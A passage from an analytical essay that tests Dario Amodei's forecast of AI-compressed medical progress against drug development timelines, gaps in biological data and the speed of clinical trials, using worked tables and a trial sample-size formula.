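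Better knowledge of a target might shorten the trials. McNamee and colleagues found that drugs took an average of 8.5 years from first trial to approval if testing began after research on the target had levelled off, and 11.5 years if it began earlier. This is only a correlation, and an easier disease could lead to both faster research and faster trials. It is also unclear how much of the 28 years AI could remove, because for much of that time researchers were still finding out what the target did and nobody was trying to make a drug. Even a 10.8-year wait starting from a new finding made today would end in 2037, after the roadshow deadline.

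### A worked example

Most projects start from known biology, so a shorter timeline is a fairer test of the roadshow line. Suppose a treatment takes 5 years before trials, 8 in trials and 1 in review, or 14 in total. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* gives similar figures for nine companies whose drugs won approval between 2017 and 2023. The median time was 5.1 years from first financing to phase 1 and 7.9 years from phase 1 to approval. A presentation from the American think tank ITIF (2024) put the time from first patent filing or first human subject to launch at 11 to 16 years.

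The table shows what happens to a project that begins in November 2026 if different parts of the process speed up.

| What AI speeds up | Before trials | Trials | Review | Total | Speed-up | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 years | 8 years | 1 year | 14 years | None | Late 2040 |
| Work before trials, tenfold | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9.5 years | 1.5 times | Mid-2036 |
| Work before trials, which becomes instant | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 years | 1.6 times | Late 2035 |
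| Work before trials, tenfold, and trials, twofold | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 5.5 years | 2.5 times | Mid-2032 |

Making the early work ten times as fast makes the whole process only about one and a half times as fast (14 ÷ 9.5). Even an AI that produced a perfect candidate immediately would save only another six months. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, makes the same point without numbers.

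On these assumptions, a treatment begun now could win approval a few months before the roadshow deadline of November 2036. That is possible, although MIT Technology Review claimed otherwise, but it leaves almost no room for failure and almost no time for patients to start taking the drug. The approval date also depends on how long testing and review take. It would be 2035 with the 8.3-year median that Brown and colleagues found for the two together, and 2037 with the X account's median of 10 years. In Smith and colleagues' data, a quarter of successful cancer drugs took 11.8 years or longer, so those would miss the deadline even if they needed no work before trials.

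Drugs already in trials have a better chance, but most of them came from research that predates powerful AI. If one of them cured Alzheimer's, part of the roadshow line would come true, but that wouldn't show that AI had compressed a century of progress.

### Delay and rate

The example follows one treatment from start to finish, so it measures a delay, the time that treatment takes. Amodei forecasts a century of progress in a decade, which Angelo noted he has called "the compressed 21st century". That forecast is mainly about a rate, the amount of progress each year. The rate can be high even when the delay is long. A ship may take a month to cross an ocean, but the port at the other end can still receive ten ships a day if enough set out.

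Wong and colleagues counted 367 approvals from 2015 to 2022, or about 46 a year. Suppose that from November 2026 AI adds 460 successful projects a year, ten times that rate, and that each takes 9.5 years. Patients would notice no difference until mid-2036, because approvals would still come from older projects at 46 a year. Another 460 a year would then arrive. The total for the decade to November 2036 would be 690 approvals instead of 460, or 15 years' worth at the old rate. The next decade would bring more than 4,600, or over a century's worth.

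This count is crude because it treats a cure and a slightly better blood-pressure pill as equals, and it assumes that hospitals, volunteers and money for trials also multiply. Still, it shows why the timing objection applies so unequally to Amodei's statements. In the roadshow line, he promises an outcome for patients by a date, so a delay of nine or ten years counts heavily against it. The delay barely affects the essay's claim that the major discoveries could come ten times as often, because scientists could make a century's worth of discoveries in ten years while the resulting treatments were still in trials.

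Amodei's original forecast promised both scientific and medical progress. If medical progress means approved treatments, the first decade in the illustration brings 15 years of it rather than 100, unless trials speed up too. Amodei expects them to, but only the medical half of his forecast depends on it.

A higher success rate would produce more treatments, but the first one would not arrive sooner. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that Amodei confused the two effects in an interview. A trial of a better drug is more likely to succeed, but its staff still have to recruit patients and follow them over time. If 26 of the 120 cancer drugs had won approval instead of 13, patients would have had twice as many new treatments after the same wait.

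A long delay does slow the rate of progress, however, when one treatment depends on the results of another. Developers can test a hundred unrelated drugs at once, but they must wait for a trial to finish before they can design a drug around its results. UCSF Health reports that insights from earlier Alzheimer's trials helped researchers develop the antibodies that finally worked. Among other things, they learned to select patients at a relatively early stage of the disease. If a disease needs three such rounds of 9.5 years each, the third treatment arrives after 28.5 years, however many laboratories are working on it.

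A company can develop a drug faster when it has already developed others for the same disease. Elexacaftor, one of the two quickest drugs in Brown and colleagues' study, was part of Vertex Pharmaceuticals' fourth approved treatment for cystic fibrosis. The first three had each spent more than 2,000 days in clinical development, about twice as long as elexacaftor. Brown's team credited experience and greater certainty about what regulators wanted, so the faster development depended on the three slower ones before it.

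Medicine has often reduced deaths from a disease through many successive improvements. People in rich countries are now about a quarter as likely to die from cardiovascular disease as people of the same age were in the 1950s, Saloni Dattani writes in Works in Progress' *Every disease is a policy failure*. She lists statins, cholesterol testing, bypass surgery, pacemakers and campaigns against smoking among the advances made since. Some of these could have happened in parallel, which supports Amodei's hope of compressing them into less time. But heart disease is still common after seven decades of such advances.

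### If the clock starts later

All these dates assume that the ten years began in November 2026, but the essay's ten years start only when powerful AI arrives. If that happened in early 2028, a project begun then would, in the illustration, finish in the second half of 2037, which is too late for the roadshow line but within the essay's ten years. So showing that something can't happen by 2036 doesn't refute the essay.

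A typical project would still take up 9.5 of the ten years, whether they began in 2026 or 2032. The essay also allows for a faster case, in which 50 to 100 years of progress take five. A typical drug begun in those five years would not win approval before they ended, although one that moved through trials as fast as osimertinib could. If progress is measured by approved treatments, the five-year forecast depends on that speed becoming typical.

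## Is intelligence what medicine lacks?

Research before the first human trial takes up most of the time between a discovery and a treatment, and Amodei expects AI to shorten this stage the most. His argument assumes that the research is slow largely because too few brilliant people are doing it. Many of his critics think that it is slow because scientists know too little about the body, and that reasoning cannot replace facts nobody has collected.

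Amodei accepts that this can happen. In his 2024 essay, he gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of ingenious theories but can't choose between them because their accelerators produce so little data. He writes that superintelligent physicists might do little better, except by building a bigger accelerator sooner. So the two sides disagree about how closely biology resembles particle physics, and about how quickly AI could build tools that produce more biological data.

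### How much of biology is missing?

Rich Law estimated the shortage in an X post on 11 November, which Marcus copied: "The data exists for <1% of biology." Law gave no source for the figure. The closest comparison is Ricks's guess that people may know about 10% of biology, but that is at least ten times higher and is about knowledge rather than data, so it doesn't support Law's number.

Any such percentage also requires a known total. Although scientists can count human genes, they can't count everything each gene's protein does in every cell type, at every age and in every disease. Law's "<1%" is best read as an emphatic way of saying "very little".

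Amodei thinks good data are scarcer than data in general. He used to measure thousands of proteins at once, and he recalls that the measurements left out a lot, including which types of cell the proteins came from and where in the cell they had been. In *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, Alex Plesa (2026) describes a similar problem in studying a white blood cell as it chases bacteria. The best method is to kill the cell and measure 20,000 variables once. He argues that existing instruments can be any two of fast, broad and harmless to the cell, but not all three.

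With a million more dead cells, biologists could calculate better averages, but they still couldn't follow one cell to see what determines where it goes. Plesa therefore wants new instruments rather than more data of this kind. If he is right, Law's percentage could rise a lot without bringing cures much closer.

### Why AI did so well with proteins

People who say AI can transform biology usually cite AlphaFold. In August 2026, a former neuroscience researcher argued in Transformer, an online publication about AI, that AlphaFold is a misleading guide to disease. Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold, could train it on the Protein Data Bank, a huge, clean collection of known protein structures. The company also knew that the answer would be a three-dimensional shape, and scientists already had ways of checking it. Emilia Javorsky, a doctor who works on AI policy, similarly said in an interview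 with the Center for Humane Technology that scientists around the world had spent decades filling the data bank before any AI could learn from it.

Cancer research has no equivalent. Javorsky says the United States lacks even a shared national collection of the genetic data and scans that hospitals already gather. Researchers also don't know what form a cure would take. It could be a simple chemical, a treatment made of living cells or something else.

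The Transformer article also argues that AI is strongest with single molecules, the level of biology furthest from the diseases that kill most people. Above molecules come cells, organs and the whole body. Before a breast cancer spreads, for example, the tumour releases proteins into the blood that prepare other organs for its arrival. An AI could predict the shape of all of those proteins without explaining why they help the cancer spread.

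That distance matters less for designing drugs than for understanding disease. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, and knowing the protein's shape helps chemists judge whether a drug will fit. But they still have to know which protein to target, because even a drug that fits perfectly won't help a patient if that protein doesn't drive the disease.

Javorsky adds that AI can't calculate the rest from the laws of physics. Even with computer chips covering the whole Earth, she says, simulating one person's biology for a week would take as long as the age of the universe. But AI may not need to simulate biology this way. AlphaFold learned patterns from known structures in the Protein Data Bank, and according to Amodei it did much better than decades of careful physics modelling. The lack of a similar database for whole bodies is a more serious obstacle than the limits of simulation.

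### Data that grow as slowly as people age

Some of the missing data can only be collected slowly. Transformer wrote that the data cancer researchers need must be "grown, imperfectly, at the pace of natural aging". When a tumour stops responding to a drug, doctors can take a sample, but it captures only some of the cells at one moment, and measuring what is inside them kills them. Researchers can watch cells evolve in a dish, but without the rest of the body. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer about an even slower measurement, primate lifespan, which no laboratory can practically collect in bulk.

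Mice have much faster life cycles than people, but they are a poor substitute for them. Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that more than 90% of cancer treatments that work in mice fail in humans.

Existing data can also be disorganised or unreliable. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, quoted in Transformer, says researchers have "piles and piles of data" but don't know how to clean and categorise them, or even whether anyone can. American hospitals designed their electronic records mainly for billing, according to Javorsky, and up to 70% of biomedical findings don't hold up when other scientists repeat the work. An AI trained on those findings would learn the errors too. It could order experiments to check the doubtful findings, but those experiments would take laboratory time.

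However, waiting for people to age mainly delays studies that haven't started yet. UK Biobank has already followed 500,000 people for about two decades with scans and detailed measurements, and an AI can use those data now. Javorsky credits this collection, analysed with ordinary machine learning, for recent headlines about predicting Alzheimer's ten years early. If a study has also kept frozen blood, scientists can measure it again with better instruments later.

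Researchers can also examine people of 40, 50, 60 and 70 in the same year and infer how a disease usually develops. This is less reliable than following the same people as they age, because today's 70-year-olds grew up with different food and medicine from today's 40-year-olds and had different smoking habits. Neither method can show what happens to patients ten years after they take a drug that doesn't exist yet.

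### The view from inside drug development

Javorsky (2026) argues from experience in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* that intelligence "was definitely not the bottleneck" in developing new therapies. She has worked in basic science, co-founded companies, conducted clinical trials and dealt with regulation. She blames missing data, the complexity of biology, regulation and bad incentives.

This experience is valuable because it covers almost the whole path from laboratory to patient. But all of it was with human teams, and teams seldom notice the ideas they failed to have. Like Amodei, Javorsky has a professional interest in the answer, because she directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against a race to build superintelligence.

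Her argument from statistics is weaker than her argument from experience. She writes that, by some estimates, medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, yet drug approvals barely rose. Doubling every 73 days means growing 32-fold each year. Understanding of disease doesn't grow that fast, so the estimate presumably measures published information. The comparison shows that information can grow without producing cures, but it doesn't test Amodei's claim that exceptional researchers are scarce.

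A summary of Javorsky's essay also describes cancer mortality as largely flat, although Amodei cites a 2% annual fall in death rates. Both could be right if she means the number of deaths, which can stay level in a growing and ageing population even as the rate falls. The rate is the better measure of progress in treatment and prevention, and falling 2% a year reduces it by a third in 20 years.

Progress also differs greatly between illnesses, so one family's experience is not a good guide to medicine as a whole. Javorsky lost her father to cancer of the oesophagus. When she was at medical school, about 20% of patients survived for five years, and 14 years later 21.9% did. Treatment for the illness that killed Amodei's father improved far faster.

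Javorsky's better argument is that science already has more trained people than it has benches and equipment for them. If so, millions of virtual biologists would be like Amodei's pilots without planes. Amodei could reply that better scientists would make better use of each bench, and that major discoveries have often come from small, scrappy projects. How much that would help depends on how many of today's experiments are badly chosen, and neither of them estimates this.

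In March 2026, Marcus agreed with much of Javorsky's essay but thought it underrated the importance of better algorithms. He wrote that beating cancer would also require "deeper forms of artificial intelligence". He doubts that today's AI is good enough, so, like Amodei, he believes that a shortage of intelligence is part of the problem.

Some cancer researchers who use AI take a middle position. Trey Ideker, who leads a government-funded programme to match cancer treatments to patients, told Fortune (2025) that AI and big data could "absolutely" make a massive dent in cancer within eight years. He said AI alone would not solve it, and the magazine said the bottleneck was data rather than computing power. Ideker's forecast is much more hopeful than Law's "few better drugs", although both men complain about missing data.

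### Four conditions with different gaps

The objection is stronger for some diseases than for others. Transformer contrasts cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's with sickle cell disease, which has a single molecular cause. A one-letter change in a gene alters haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, which deforms the cells. Scientists traced the disease to abnormal haemoglobin in 1949, but regulators first approved a CRISPR treatment for it in 2023. For most of those 74 years, researchers knew the cause but lacked a tool to correct it. That supports Amodei's emphasis on tools, but none of the conditions in the roadshow line has such a simple cause.

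**Cancer** is more than 200 diseases, according to Transformer, and Marcus gave the same reason for expecting it to outlast the decade. The number alone need not make Amodei's forecast wrong, because separate teams of AI researchers could work on all of them at once. Evolution is a harder problem, because a drug kills sensitive cells while resistant ones survive and multiply, leaving doctors with a different tumour to treat. The Cancer Research Institute's *Noodling the Impact of AI on the Immunotherapy Landscape*, an account of a 2026 conference panel, describes treatments that work "until the cancer adapts and escapes". Researchers often can't design the next drug until they have seen how the cancer escaped the last one.

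Dr Zhou, one of the panellists, predicted that generative AI would "hit a wall" because it can't predict what scientists can't check in the physical world. AI can still make such predictions, but nobody will know which are right.

Research has also made cancer look more complicated. In 2000 scientists listed six "hallmarks", the basic traits that make cells cancerous, and by 2022 the list had grown to at least 14, Javorsky reports. Amodei knows that cancer varies and adapts. He hopes for treatments fitted to each tumour's genes and for drugs that attack cancer early. Early treatment would avoid part of the problem, because a young tumour has had less time to diversify.

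The damage from Alzheimer's disease builds up over decades, much of it before the patient notices anything wrong. By the time someone sees a doctor about memory loss, the early stages have passed, usually unrecorded. Amodei and his critics broadly agree that researchers lack good measurements of the disease. He writes that scientists have struggled to find the cause, which is connected in some complicated way with the protein amyloid. But he thinks Alzheimer's is "exactly the type of problem" that better measuring tools can solve, and that prevention may be fairly simple once researchers understand the disease.

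**Heart disease.** The most common form of heart disease also takes decades to develop, as fatty deposits narrow the arteries. But doctors already know several of its main causes, and they can measure cholesterol and blood pressure long before a heart attack. Amodei points out that deaths from heart disease have fallen by more than half, and he expects it to be easier than cancer or Alzheimer's. The argument from missing data is weakest for heart disease, where much of the remaining work is treating people early enough and for long enough.

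Psychiatrists diagnose depression and schizophrenia from what patients say and do, because no routine blood test or brain scan can confirm either. The American criteria for major depression require at least five of nine symptoms, so two patients with the diagnosis can have only one symptom in common. Researchers looking for a biological cause may therefore be studying several illnesses under one name, with no independent measurement to tell them apart.

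Alheli Picazo replied to the forecast on X with "That's not how mental illness works", and Marcus dismissed it as fantasy. Neither explained why in those posts, but the lack of biological markers for mental illness is a good reason for doubt. Effective treatment is still possible without them, though. Doctors found the first antidepressants and antipsychotics largely by accident in the 1950s, well before anyone could explain how they worked.

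Amodei calls his forecast for mental illness a guess. He suspects that mental illness involves both faulty chemistry and something wrong in the brain's network of cells, and that many genes contribute. He expects tools that measure and alter the brains of living people to bring rapid progress. He also mentions AI that helps with behavioural treatment, which wouldn't require a biological explanation first.

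### Can AI supply the missing measurements?

Amodei's main reply to the objection is that sufficiently intelligent researchers would collect the missing facts. He writes that the most important discoveries are powerful because they "cut through intrinsic complexity and data limitations". Advanced microscopes, for example, let biologists see what cells are doing, and optogenetics lets them make a nerve cell fire by shining light on it.

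Cheap gene sequencing is an example of a tool that ended a shortage. Biology did lack genetic data in 1990, and a critic could have mistaken that shortage for a permanent one. Reading the first human genome took an international project about 13 years. A laboratory can now read one in a day or so, at a cost several orders of magnitude lower.

CRISPR illustrates a different kind of shortage. Biologists knew about the bacterial system long before anyone used it to edit genes. They spent some of that time learning how it worked, but Amodei thinks cleverer people would have seen its potential sooner. Interpretation is sometimes scarce today as well. Fine and Groh (2026), in *Philosophy of Biology*, argue that better theory can help biologists with the problems that very large molecular datasets create.

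Anthropic has tried this idea on a small scale. In September, Bassi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that the company's researchers had about 950 AI agents search a huge DNA database, and that the agents found a previously unknown enzyme system resembling CRISPR. The AI did most of the work on its own. But the company's experts don't know what the system does, so it may or may not prove useful. The search shows that AI can find things people have overlooked in existing data, but it still takes experiments to learn what they are good for.

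Better tools also depend partly on better knowledge. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to the 2024 essay, argues that inventions such as CRISPR and mRNA vaccines ultimately come from a deeper understanding of biology. It identifies the speed of experiments and the complexity of living systems as the main limits on that understanding. If each new tool depends on knowledge gained with the previous one, AI can shorten each step, but the steps still have to happen in order.

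Governments and investors are already paying to fill some of the gaps. In October 2026 the NIH (2026), the American government's medical research agency, announced work with the Department of Energy and the research organisation Biohub on data for AI models that predict how cells respond to disease and treatment. Jory Bell, who invests in AI-driven biology at Playground Global, told Transformer that he now tends to favour companies with a new way of producing data that nobody else has.

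All this answers the complaint that AI can only analyse what people give it. AI would help most where cell experiments take days or weeks and a laboratory can run thousands at once.

AI would help less with research that requires manual work. Kimmel told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology, which requires many small decisions in response to faint signals. Transformer's writer thinks robots that can handle wriggling mouse pups are years away, if not decades. Until then, AI would have to direct human researchers, as a senior scientist directs graduate students, and the number of trained people and equipped laboratories would limit the pace of research.

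Mental illness is a difficult case for the reply, because some of the best tools work only in animals. Optogenetics, for example, requires scientists to alter nerve cells genetically and deliver light to them. They can do this routinely in mice but not in people with depression, and mice can't report symptoms such as hopelessness.

Better instruments also can't make a slow disease develop faster. Suppose that in 2029 AI invents a harmless scanner that records everything of interest in a living brain. Within a year, doctors could compare thousands of healthy people with thousands of Alzheimer's patients, which might well reveal what goes wrong. But they would have to wait until 2039 to see how the same healthy brains changed over ten years, and until 2049 to see changes over twenty. Amodei's hopes for Alzheimer's therefore depend on researchers learning enough from the early comparison and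 existing long-term records to prevent the disease without watching it develop from the start.

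## Could AI make clinical trials much faster?

Even if developers completely understood a disease, they would still have to test treatments in people. Ricks called getting proof from randomized trials the slowest part of the process. Amodei agrees that trials today are too slow, but he thinks they can become much faster. In his 2024 essay, he suggests that trials could take about a year from start to finish for a drug that works very well. Successful drugs now typically take about eight years from the first human test to approval.

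How far AI can close that gap depends on which stages of a trial take the most time. Researchers design the trial, open sites (the hospitals and clinics that will treat the patients), recruit patients, wait for outcomes, analyse the results and write them up. Recruiting and waiting overlap because doctors follow the first patients while later ones are still joining.

### Designing the trial and opening sites

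Each trial follows a protocol, a written plan that specifies who may join, what treatment they get and what researchers will measure. Liddicoat, Lenarczyk and colleagues (2025), in *A policy framework for leveraging generative AI to address enduring challenges*, report that more than 40% of trials have flawed protocols, and they propose language models built specifically for trial design. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes two existing tools: AutoTrial, which drafts the rules on who may join, and Trial Pathfinder, which tests looser rules on past patients' records. Looser rules make recruitment easier, so better design may save more time in recruitment than in drafting the protocol.

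Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said that drafting a protocol with Claude saves weeks, according to R&D World. He advised companies not to let Claude write trials and deal with the FDA unsupervised.

Opening trial sites takes longer than it used to. In phase 3 trials, the average time from protocol approval to the first patient's visit rose from 163 days in 2011–2015 to 211 days in 2016–2021. These figures are from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, an American research group, and appear in CenterWatch's *Phase 3 trials significantly rising in complexity, says CSDD*. In an earlier Tufts survey, covered in CenterWatch's *Tufts CSDD* (2018), companies linked 61% of the time spent choosing and opening sites to tasks such as negotiating contracts and budgets.

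AI seems to help most with choosing trial sites. Novartis says it turned a selection process of four to six weeks into a two-hour meeting, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI Reshapes Drug Development Workflows, But Breakthrough Molecules Still Elusive*. That is one company's account, and published research on this is scarce. Saram Consulting's *Four Points of Accuracy, Fifty Points of Marketing* (2026) cites a review of 108 studies of machine learning in trials, only two of which used it to select sites. Saving a month helps, but it shortens a seven-month start-up by only about a seventh, and each hospital still has to sign a contract.

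### Recruiting patients

Recruitment takes more than twice as long as start-up. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that recruitment time rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025, even as drug companies adopted AI. This rise doesn't show that the tools failed. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that cancer trials recruited faster in 2025. The overall figure rose because these trials are slow to fill and made up a larger share of the total.

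The best evidence for AI in recruitment comes from a randomized trial described in Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*. Researchers at the Boston hospital group randomly divided 4,476 patients into two groups. Staff read the medical records of one group to see who could join a heart failure trial. For the other group, an AI tool read the records and staff quickly checked the patients it picked out. Over the same period, the AI-assisted method found 458 eligible patients and the manual method found 284. Staff then telephoned the eligible patients without knowing which method had found them, and 35 people from the AI group joined, compared with 19 from the other.

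The lead author concluded that AI could almost halve the time a trial needs to recruit. But so few people joined that the results are consistent with anything from a negligible gain to a threefold one. Three authors hold shares in a company called AIwithCare. Of the 458 people found with AI, 423 did not join, so finding patients faster solves only part of the recruitment problem.

Other results are weaker. Saram Consulting, which appears to have missed the Boston trial, considers the strongest evidence to be a randomized comparison using the old records of 355 cancer patients, in which AI assistance raised the accuracy of record-checking from 71.5% to 76.1%. A tool called TrialGPT cut screening time by 42.6% in a test with only two doctors. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* notes that nobody has yet shown whether such savings carry over to ordinary hospitals.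 The British company GSK hopes to speed up its trials by 15% with AI and other digital tools, a more modest target than that of the Boston researchers.

### Reports in minutes

Anthropic's founders told investors that the company's work with drug makers can cut the time it takes to write trial reports "from months to minutes". Anthropic's *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude* describes a similar gain at Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic. A clinical study report can run to 300 pages, and Novo's writers used to finish an average of 2.3 a year. Novo now says it can produce the documents in 10 minutes instead of more than 10 weeks.

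A Novo director quoted on the same page gives a smaller figure, a 90% cut in writing time, which would reduce ten weeks to one. Perhaps Claude produces a draft in minutes and people spend the rest of the week working on it. Staff still review and approve each report, though that stage now takes half as long.

Even the larger figure is small compared with the whole process. If a company saved ten weeks after each of three trials, it would save 30 weeks at most, or about 7% of an eight-year programme. Anthropic also says on its page that medicines are reaching patients faster than ever, but gives no figures for this.

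### Waiting for outcomes

Some researchers hope to use simulation to reduce the number of patients they need to follow, though no software can make patients respond or relapse sooner. Marc Raynaud and colleagues discussed this idea in a review published in *Nature Reviews Bioengineering* on 10 September 2026, which Nordqvist (2026) summarises in *How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry*. They proposed a framework for using AI to match patients to trials, organise evidence and decide earlier whether a treatment deserves further testing. They also examined digital twins (computer models that simulate aspects of a patient or an organ) and comparison groups assembled from existing records.

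If a digital twin could predict how a patient would have fared without the drug, a trial would need fewer people in its control group. That would shorten recruitment, but it would still take as long to see whether the drug helped the patients taking it. The prediction could also be wrong. According to Medical Brief, people in trials tend to feel better than other patients because they expect the drug to work and get more medical attention. Comparing them with simulated patients, or with patients outside the trial, could therefore make a useless drug look effective.

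Raynaud's team stressed that the tools need validation and human oversight. They assessed methods and examples in their review, which doesn't show that AI has made trials faster. John Concato, an FDA official quoted by Medical Brief, said the main risk was getting "the wrong answer to the question of whether a drug works".

The table applies fairly generous savings to an imaginary phase 3 trial. The current figures for opening sites and recruitment are close to the averages above, and the others are assumptions.

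| Part of the trial | Now | With AI | Evidence that AI can shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 months | 2 months | Anthropic's statement that it saves weeks |
| Opening sites | 7 | 4 | Novartis's account of choosing sites |
| Recruitment | 16 | 8 | A randomized trial at one hospital group |
| Waiting after the last patient joins | 12 | 12 | None |
| Analysis and report | 4 | 2 | Novo Nordisk's account |
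| Total | 42 months | 28 months | |

The trial becomes one and a half times as fast, which is useful but far from what Amodei's forecast requires. Waiting now takes up almost half of the total time, up from less than a third.

### Amodei's reply: most drugs barely work

In his essay, Amodei accepts that trials involve unnecessary bureaucracy but blames much of their slowness on drugs that offer little benefit. The average cancer drug, he writes, extends life by a few months and has significant side effects. Researchers need very large trials to tell such a small benefit from chance. If AI produced drugs that worked much better, the trials could be smaller and shorter.

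Statisticians can calculate how much smaller. Take a trial that compares survival in two groups of equal size, one on the new treatment and one on the control. The number of deaths it needs, counting both groups together, is about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln HR)²

HR, the hazard ratio, is the death rate on the treatment divided by the death rate on the control. An HR of 0.75 means that at any given time patients on the treatment are dying at three-quarters of the control group's rate. "ln" is the natural logarithm, which is zero when HR is 1 and moves further from zero as the two rates diverge. The 1.96 gives the trial at most a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. The 4 applies when patients are split equally between the two groups, and would be larger if the split were unequal.

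For an HR of 0.75, ln HR is −0.288 and its square is 0.083. The top of the fraction is 4 × 2.8², or 31.4, so the trial needs about 380 deaths. For an HR of 0.5, it needs only about 66. Doubling the reduction in the death rate, from a quarter to a half, therefore cuts the number of deaths needed by more than four-fifths.

Researchers count deaths rather than patients because a patient who is still alive provides little information about who lives longer. To estimate how long a trial would take, suppose that half the patients on the control treatment die within 12 months, death rates stay constant, and recruitment continues until enough patients have died.

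| HR | Median survival on the treatment | Deaths needed | Duration with 25 new patients a month | Duration with 50 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 months | About 2,800 | 131 months | 74 months |
| 0.75 | 16 months | About 380 | 31 months | 20 months |
| 0.5 | 24 months | About 66 | 12 months | 8 months |

The drug in the middle row, which adds four months of life, resembles those Amodei complains about. Replacing it with one that halves the death rate cuts the trial from 31 months to 12. The trial's length falls proportionally less than the number of deaths it needs to record, partly because patients on a better drug take longer to die. Doubling recruitment, which is roughly what the Boston researchers hope AI can do, would cut the trial from 31 months to 20. Both changes together would cut it to eight.

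So Amodei's argument is sound, and it answers part of Ruxandra Teslo's objection in Asimov Press that better drugs make trials more likely to succeed but no quicker. She is correct if "better" means more likely to work, but a drug with a stronger effect does shorten the trial. Teslo concedes in a footnote that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, though she doesn't think this is a general solution.

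Some recent drugs have effects of about this size. Works in Progress reports that new treatments slow the progression of certain lung, brain and pancreatic cancers, and of multiple myeloma, by more than half. Slower progression doesn't always reduce deaths by as much, but these results suggest that Amodei is counting on effects of a size medicine has achieved before.

His figure of one year is much harder to defend. The eight months in the table cover one trial, excluding the time to open sites or write up the results, and drugs usually go through three phases. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says won approval in nine months and arguably should have done so in about two. That approval was an emergency authorization, and full approval in the United States came later. The trial was also unusually quick because Pfizer and BioNTech recruited more than 43,000 volunteers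 during a pandemic, so infections accumulated within weeks. Of the first 170 cases, 162 were in people who received the placebo. Even osimertinib, a lung cancer drug that was exceptionally quick by ordinary standards, took 2.7 years.

Amodei's forecast depends heavily on that one-year figure, because he allows each disease "a few tries". If AI cut the work before trials to six months, and trials and review took a year, three successive tries would take four and a half years. If trials and review still took about eight years, three tries would take more than 25.

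### Rare events, late harm and a shortage of patients

The formula gives the number of deaths or other events a trial needs, but how quickly those events happen depends on the disease. Suppose a preventive drug halves the risk of an event that happens to 1% of people a year. The trial still needs 66 events, so researchers would have to follow about 8,800 people for a year, or almost 3,000 for three years. If the drug cut the risk by only a quarter, they would need more than 43,000 people for a year.

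Teslo uses osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, to illustrate the problem. Scientists can test osteoporosis drugs unusually reliably in rats, and 83.7% of the drugs that reach phase 3 succeed in it, compared with an average of about 57.8% for all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development. Fractures are fairly rare and unpredictable, so a phase 3 trial usually follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. These trials are still slow and unattractive to investors, despite good drugs and good animal models.

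A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's would take even longer if researchers had to start with healthy people in middle age. Even if the drug prevented the disease completely, researchers couldn't tell after a year, because hardly anyone in either group would have developed it by then. Amodei's reply works best for advanced cancers, where researchers can see the benefit of an effective drug within months.

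A short trial can also miss harm that appears late. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, went on the market in 1999. In a later trial of about 2,600 people, 46 of those taking it had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on placebo. According to the original analysis, the difference became apparent only after 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004.

Small trials can also miss rare side effects. In the 12-month example above, about 300 patients join and 150 of them take the drug. If it causes liver failure in one person in 1,000, there is only about a 14% chance that even one case will appear in the trial. Doctors may accept that uncertainty for a drug that doubles survival in a deadly cancer, but it would not be worth accepting for a pill that healthy people take for decades.

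Recruitment also depends on how many patients are willing and eligible. According to *Translating evidence into practice*, about 7% of adults with cancer join treatment studies. Mihaela van der Schaar and colleagues write in their manifesto *Revolutionizing Clinical Trials* (2025) that trials typically exclude more than three-quarters of patients. If AI created ten times as many cancer drugs worth testing and trials stayed the same size, about 70% of patients would have to take part.

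Stronger drugs would ease this shortage. In the table, with 25 new patients a month, the trial of the stronger drug needs about 300 people, compared with about 775 for the weaker one. Running ten times as many trials of about 300 people would require about 27% of patients to join, which is easier to imagine but still almost four times the present share.

### Can researchers measure something sooner?

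When a trial's final outcome takes years to appear, measuring a surrogate endpoint instead can avoid most of the wait. Cholesterol is one of the most successful examples. The Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration combined the results of 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants. For each reduction of 1 millimole per litre in LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, the risk of heart attacks, strokes and procedures to open blocked arteries fell by about a fifth. Researchers can measure a drug's effect on LDL within weeks, long before enough participants have had heart attacks to show whether the drug prevents them.

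Drugs that improved one surrogate, irregular heartbeats, more than doubled the death rate in a trial. In the 1980s doctors knew that people with extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and they assumed that drugs that suppressed those beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

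Even a good surrogate can fail with a new kind of drug. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by about 25% and sharply raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol. But in a trial of some 15,000 people, 93 of those taking it died, compared with 59 in the control group. A surrogate reflects a drug's effects along only one pathway, but its other effects also matter to patients. Old surrogates are least reliable for new kinds of treatment, which Amodei hopes AI will invent.

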